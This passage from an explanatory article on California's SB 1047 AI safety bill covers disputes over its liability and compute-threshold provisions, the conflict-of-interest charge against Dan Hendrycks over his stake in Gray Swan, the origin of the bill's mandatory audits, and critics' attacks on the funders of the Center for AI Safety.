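In August the legislature replaced the bill's penalty of perjury with ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the state. Brookings doubted that this would change much, because perjury convictions were rare. But the amendment removed the only basis for the claim that developers could go to prison. Newsom vetoed the bill a month later.

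Wiener's argument about lawsuits was weaker. He wrote in July that people could already sue a developer whose model harmed them, and that the bill's liability was far narrower. Under the bill, he said, only the Attorney General could sue, and only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the bill did not yet require a catastrophe for civil penalties. Brookings described that requirement as a late change, which the AI company Anthropic had requested, and noted that the Attorney General could previously have sued over negligent safety practices before any harm. The July version therefore created new liability, although only for developers of covered models.

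The two sides also disagreed about whether a company could avoid the bill by leaving California. Wiener said that it applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was based, so a company could avoid it only by giving up the California market. Andreessen Horowitz answered that the text contained no such rule and that courts presume a state's laws don't apply outside its borders. Wiener had compared the bill to California's privacy law but cited no clause in the bill itself. A sentence in the definition of "developer" could have resolved the dispute.

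Brookings published its review on 27 September, two days before the veto. It identified four widespread misrepresentations of the bill, about perjury, the shutdown clause, the coverage of startups and the degree of certainty required. It accepted that the June wording on shutdown was ambiguous. It rejected the common claim, which Midha had made in similar words, that developers had to prove their models safe in every possible use. The bill had required only "reasonable assurance". Brookings thought this misreading had probably helped persuade legislators to replace the phrase with "reasonable care", a more familiar but probably less demanding legal standard.

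### The threshold in hindsight

In 2024 critics expected the operations threshold to cover more companies over time. Andreessen Horowitz cited an estimate that the computing used in training was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who used 3×10^25 operations in August 2024 would use about 8×10^26 by December 2026.

At least one leading company did not follow that path. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. That figure includes the training that follows a model's initial training on text, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Another participant noted that Anthropic's largest models could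 still have used more, since Kaplan said only "most".

If SB 1047 had become law in its August form, it would therefore not have covered most of these models, although they are far more capable than anything its drafters could test in 2024. The state could have lowered the threshold of 10^26 operations from 2027, but the minimum training cost of $100 million would have stayed. In 2024 Mowshowitz estimated that 10^26 operations would cost between tens and hundreds of millions of dollars. Computing has become cheaper since then, so many models below the threshold would probably have cost less than $100 million too.

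Midha correctly predicted that better algorithms would let developers match a 10^26-operation model with far fewer operations, but he wrongly concluded that the threshold would "quickly expand to cover many more models". A model that needs fewer operations falls below a fixed threshold. Wiener had included the performance clause to cover such models. He removed it to protect efficient startups, which also released efficient large companies from the bill.

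A compute threshold still has practical advantages. A developer can calculate the figure before training starts, and nobody has to choose a benchmark. It works as a rough first filter if someone keeps lowering it, though each reduction brings in smaller companies. SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns by excluding models below the threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the law's definitions by regulation.

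Kaplan was discussing another measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Loss tracks ability more closely than a count of operations does, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more computing. But it leaves out the later training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a law based on loss alone would miss some of the abilities that worried Wiener.

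California has since considered broader rules. In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended setting baseline standards for all AI companies and letting the state order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

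## Did Dan Hendrycks have a conflict of interest over Gray Swan?

Dan Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. He also co-founded Gray Swan, a young company that sold AI safety and security tools. Its first two products were Shade, which automatically attacks a model to find its weaknesses, and Cygnet, a language model built to resist such attacks. In July 2024, critics accused him of helping to write a law that would send customers to his company.

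The dispute lasted little more than a week. Gray Swan worked out of public view until its launch on 16 July, and by the next day Hendrycks was answering accusations on X. Gorrell (2024) made the fullest version of the charge in *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA’s AI Bill*, which Pirate Wires (2024) published on 19 July. One copy is dated 19 June, but this must be a mistake, because Gorrell mentions testimony that Hendrycks gave on 2 July. On 25 July Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would give up his stake.

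Gorrell's case depends on the claims that Hendrycks helped shape the bill, that the bill would create demand for Gray Swan's products, and that Hendrycks stood to profit.

Hendrycks almost certainly helped to shape the bill, but there is little evidence of what he did himself. Shortly after Wiener introduced it, Hendrycks posted a detailed defence of its provisions and linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged people to contact their legislators. In July he testified for the bill before the Assembly's judiciary committee. These actions show that he promoted the bill but don't establish that he drafted it. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, later credited him with "a big role in drafting" it but gave no details. Still, he led the organisation behind the bill and testified for it, so he had enough influence over it for his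 investments to matter.

Pirate Wires corrected the article twice. The first version wrongly stated that the Frontier Model Division could designate the outside auditors. This error made the charge look stronger, since a state office that picked auditors might have favoured a company with links to the bill's sponsor. The other correction concerned the order of events in the Action Fund's founding and did not affect the argument.

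### Would the bill have sent customers to Gray Swan?

Gorrell based this part of the charge on the bill's requirement for outside audits. Hendrycks replied on X that the audits would resemble the work of the accounting firm PwC. He wrote that an auditor would ask "did you actually do the stuff you said you did", not whether the testing had been good enough. He added that offering such audits was "not the intention or the plan for Gray Swan AI", and that as an advisor he had no part in any such efforts.

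Gorrell called these replies "unclear at best, disingenuous at worst". He argued that a firm like PwC could audit a developer only after someone had collected test data, and that a tool like Shade could collect it, so Gray Swan could profit without auditing anyone. He also pointed out that Hendrycks had described the company's current plans and had not ruled anything out.

The text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in June partly supports Hendrycks, though he drew a sharper line between the two kinds of audit than the committee did. Auditors would certify that a developer had met its duties under the bill. A developer also had to write its safety protocol objectively enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, which is close to the PwC model. But the same protocol had to name tests "sufficient to provide reasonable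 assurance" that the model posed no unreasonable risk. An auditor certifying compliance with that duty could hardly avoid asking whether the tests were good enough.

Gorrell was right that the need for testing mattered more than the audits. The bill had included a testing requirement since February, long before it added one for audits. The June text also told companies to name any third parties they relied on to validate their compliance, so the committee expected some of them to hire outside help. Hendrycks's replies about auditing did not address the part of the charge about testing.

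It is harder to say how much business the testing duty would have brought. Wiener described the companies covered as a "very small handful", and the largest of them already tested their own models. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, had promised the White House in 2023 that independent experts would do part of this testing. The bill would have made testing compulsory, but some demand already existed.

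In August, Calvin, of the Action Fund, told 80,000 Hours that meeting the bill's requirements would probably add a single-digit percentage to the cost of training a model. For a $100 million model, that means $1 million to $9 million. Companies would have spent much of this on their own staff, and Gray Swan would have had to compete for the rest, but one contract could have mattered to a company of its size. Gray Swan's contract with the British government, the only one Gorrell mentioned, was worth about £129,000.

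In its statement of 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said that its products "are not and will not be designed" to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements, and that it would not become a compliance auditor. This was the firm denial that Gorrell had found missing from Hendrycks's posts. The company's claim that it and the bill looked at "very different aspects" of AI safety is less convincing, because the British contract was for "robust safeguards and offensive cyber capability measurement", and SB 1047 would have required developers to put safeguards on their models and find out whether those models could help someone attack critical infrastructure. Gray Swan aimed to sell to AI developers of every size, so its business did not depend on the bill, but it had skills that the bill would have made more valuable.

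Gorrell also warned that Gray Swan could gain "enormous power" by setting the standards for judging whether models were safe. The bill's June text gave little support for this concern, since it left guidance to the Frontier Model Division, and developers were also to consider guidance from the federal government and reputable standard-setting organisations.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have supported this warning better. The March version required developers to follow practices generally recognised by experts "in academia or the nonprofit sector", which could have given groups like CAIS some influence. To keep its protection for honest mistakes, a developer also had to heed warnings from certain outside bodies, including any independent "capability-testing organization" that the state division or the US AI Safety Institute had cited. A testing company cited this way could have made findings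 with legal consequences for developers. The reference to nonprofit experts was gone by 5 June, and the committee removed the other provision two weeks later, before Gray Swan launched.

### Where the mandatory audits came from

The charge would be much more serious if CAIS had pressed for mandatory audits while its director owned part of a testing company, but the public record suggests that other people pressed for them.

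The bill at first required developers to conduct audits, using third parties "as appropriate". The Frontier Model Division would set up a scheme to accredit outside auditors, but no developer had to hire one. In April the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit separate from CAIS, wrote to Wiener that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It suggested that he either let the division audit developers itself or require audits by third parties that the division had certified.

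The California Senate Judiciary Committee quoted this letter at length in its analysis and took up the idea. It said independent audits "may be critical" given the technology's complexity, and suggested that Wiener consider authorising or mandating them. It also printed part of a letter from CAIS, which warned about dangerous capabilities in the next generation of models but did not ask for audits in the passage quoted.

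Calvin was more cautious than the Future of Life Institute. On The Cognitive Revolution in May, he said he was enthusiastic about third-party testing but hesitant to require developers to use accredited testers yet. He worried that a company would hire a firm like Deloitte to go through a checklist, then treat the result as permission to stop looking for problems. He wanted to know first who would count as a tester and how the state would judge the accreditation process. But he was open to giving outside testing a larger role in the bill.

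The Assembly's privacy committee made the audits compulsory on 18 June. From 2028, a developer would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The committee presented this as its own amendment. In the part of its letter that the committee reproduced, the Action Fund asked for "sensible guardrails" in general terms and did not mention auditing.

This evidence doesn't rule out a private request. The committees printed only extracts from the letters, and the privacy committee discussed at least one other provision with Wiener and the sponsors. But Calvin's remarks in May would have been odd if the aim was to create business for a colleague's company. They also make Hendrycks's defence in July a little awkward, because Calvin had feared that audits would become the kind of checklist exercise that Hendrycks now compared to PwC's work. Audits of that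 kind would have done less for safety, even though they would also have brought less business to a company that tests models.

Audits remained in dispute after the veto. When legislators narrowed SB 53, they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In 2026, Illinois passed the first American law to require third-party safety auditors, according to a California State Senate press release.

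### The stake and the divestment

Gray Swan's website listed Hendrycks as "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor". Gorrell contrasted this with Hendrycks's reply on X, where he had called himself only an advisor. The criticism was fair, because a founder usually owns part of the company and an advisor may not. On 25 July, Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks would divest his "entire financial stake", which confirmed that he had one. He would stay on as an unpaid advisor without equity.

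The company did not say how much the stake was worth, but the figure of about $20 million that has circulated is wrong. Astral Codex Ten, in a sympathetic account of the campaign for the bill, wrote that Hendrycks had given away roughly that amount of equity in an AI company after critics accused him of a conflict of interest. After readers objected, a footnote was added saying that the Gray Swan stake "wasn't worth anywhere near that amount" and that the $20 million referred to equity in Elon Musk's xAI that Hendrycks says he turned down.

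A conflict of interest exists when somebody's private interest could reasonably be expected to affect a judgement on which other people rely, whether or not it does. Hendrycks had one by this standard, because he owned part of a company that could have gained from the bill's testing duties while he was promoting the bill for a nonprofit that presented itself as working for public safety. Lobbyists often have a financial interest in the bills they support, and legislators allow for it when they know about it. The venture capital firms opposing the bill had far more money at stake, but their business was well known. Gray Swan was still out of public view when Hendrycks testified on 2 July, two weeks before its launch. Gorrell did not report whether Hendrycks had told Wiener or the committee about the company, and the answer would greatly affect how one judges his conduct.

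There is no good evidence that Hendrycks backed the bill to make money. CAIS had been warning about extinction since at least 2023, and the testing duty was already in Wiener's outline that year. Hendrycks also turned down chances to profit elsewhere. TIME reported that he held no equity in xAI and was paid $1 a year as its safety adviser, to avoid conflicts of interest. When he became an adviser to Scale AI, a company that labels training data, in November 2024, he told Goldman that he had no equity there either and would be paid $12 a year.

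Hendrycks's arrangement with xAI makes his Gray Swan stake harder to explain. He knew that owning shares in an AI company could compromise him, and he had avoided it at xAI, which the bill might have regulated, but not at Gray Swan, which might have sold services to the firms it regulated. Perhaps he saw a safety company as part of the same mission rather than as a business interest. If so, he made an error of judgement that is common among people who found companies to advance a cause.

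Gray Swan said Hendrycks was divesting "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". If he gave up his whole stake, as the company announced, he could no longer gain financially from its growth. This mattered because the legislature was still amending the bill and did not vote on the final text until the end of August. The company did not say in its statement whether he would sell the shares or hand them back, so the statement leaves open whether he made money on them.

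Divesting could not change the fact that he had held the stake while taking part in the campaign in the months before July. He also remained an adviser to the company and could still want it to do well for reasons other than money. But critics who had objected to his shares had got what they could reasonably ask for, short of his leaving the company.

### Attacks on CAIS's funders

Some critics also attacked CAIS's funders. Gorrell wrote that CAIS had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism. That movement tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many people in it worry about extinction from AI. In From the New World, Brian Chau called CAIS an "extremist organization" and "SBF-funded", a reference to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

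FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022, before the exchange went bankrupt, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). In October 2023, FTX's new managers asked a court for a subpoena to learn more about the payments. They said CAIS had rejected their earlier requests for information, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit*.

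FTX's creditors had good reason to ask about that money, but it has little to do with SB 1047, because FTX sent it between May and September 2022, at least a year before Wiener published his first outline. Open Philanthropy's grants are more relevant, since they helped sustain an organisation that later lobbied for the bill. But a foundation that funds work it believes in differs from an investor who expects a return, and neither Gorrell nor Chau showed that Open Philanthropy would profit from the bill.

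Chau called CAIS extremist, claiming that it thinks AI research is likely to cause human extinction. CAIS's 2023 statement urged the world to reduce the risk of extinction from AI but did not estimate how likely it was. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those who signed it, so by Chau's standard they held extreme views too.
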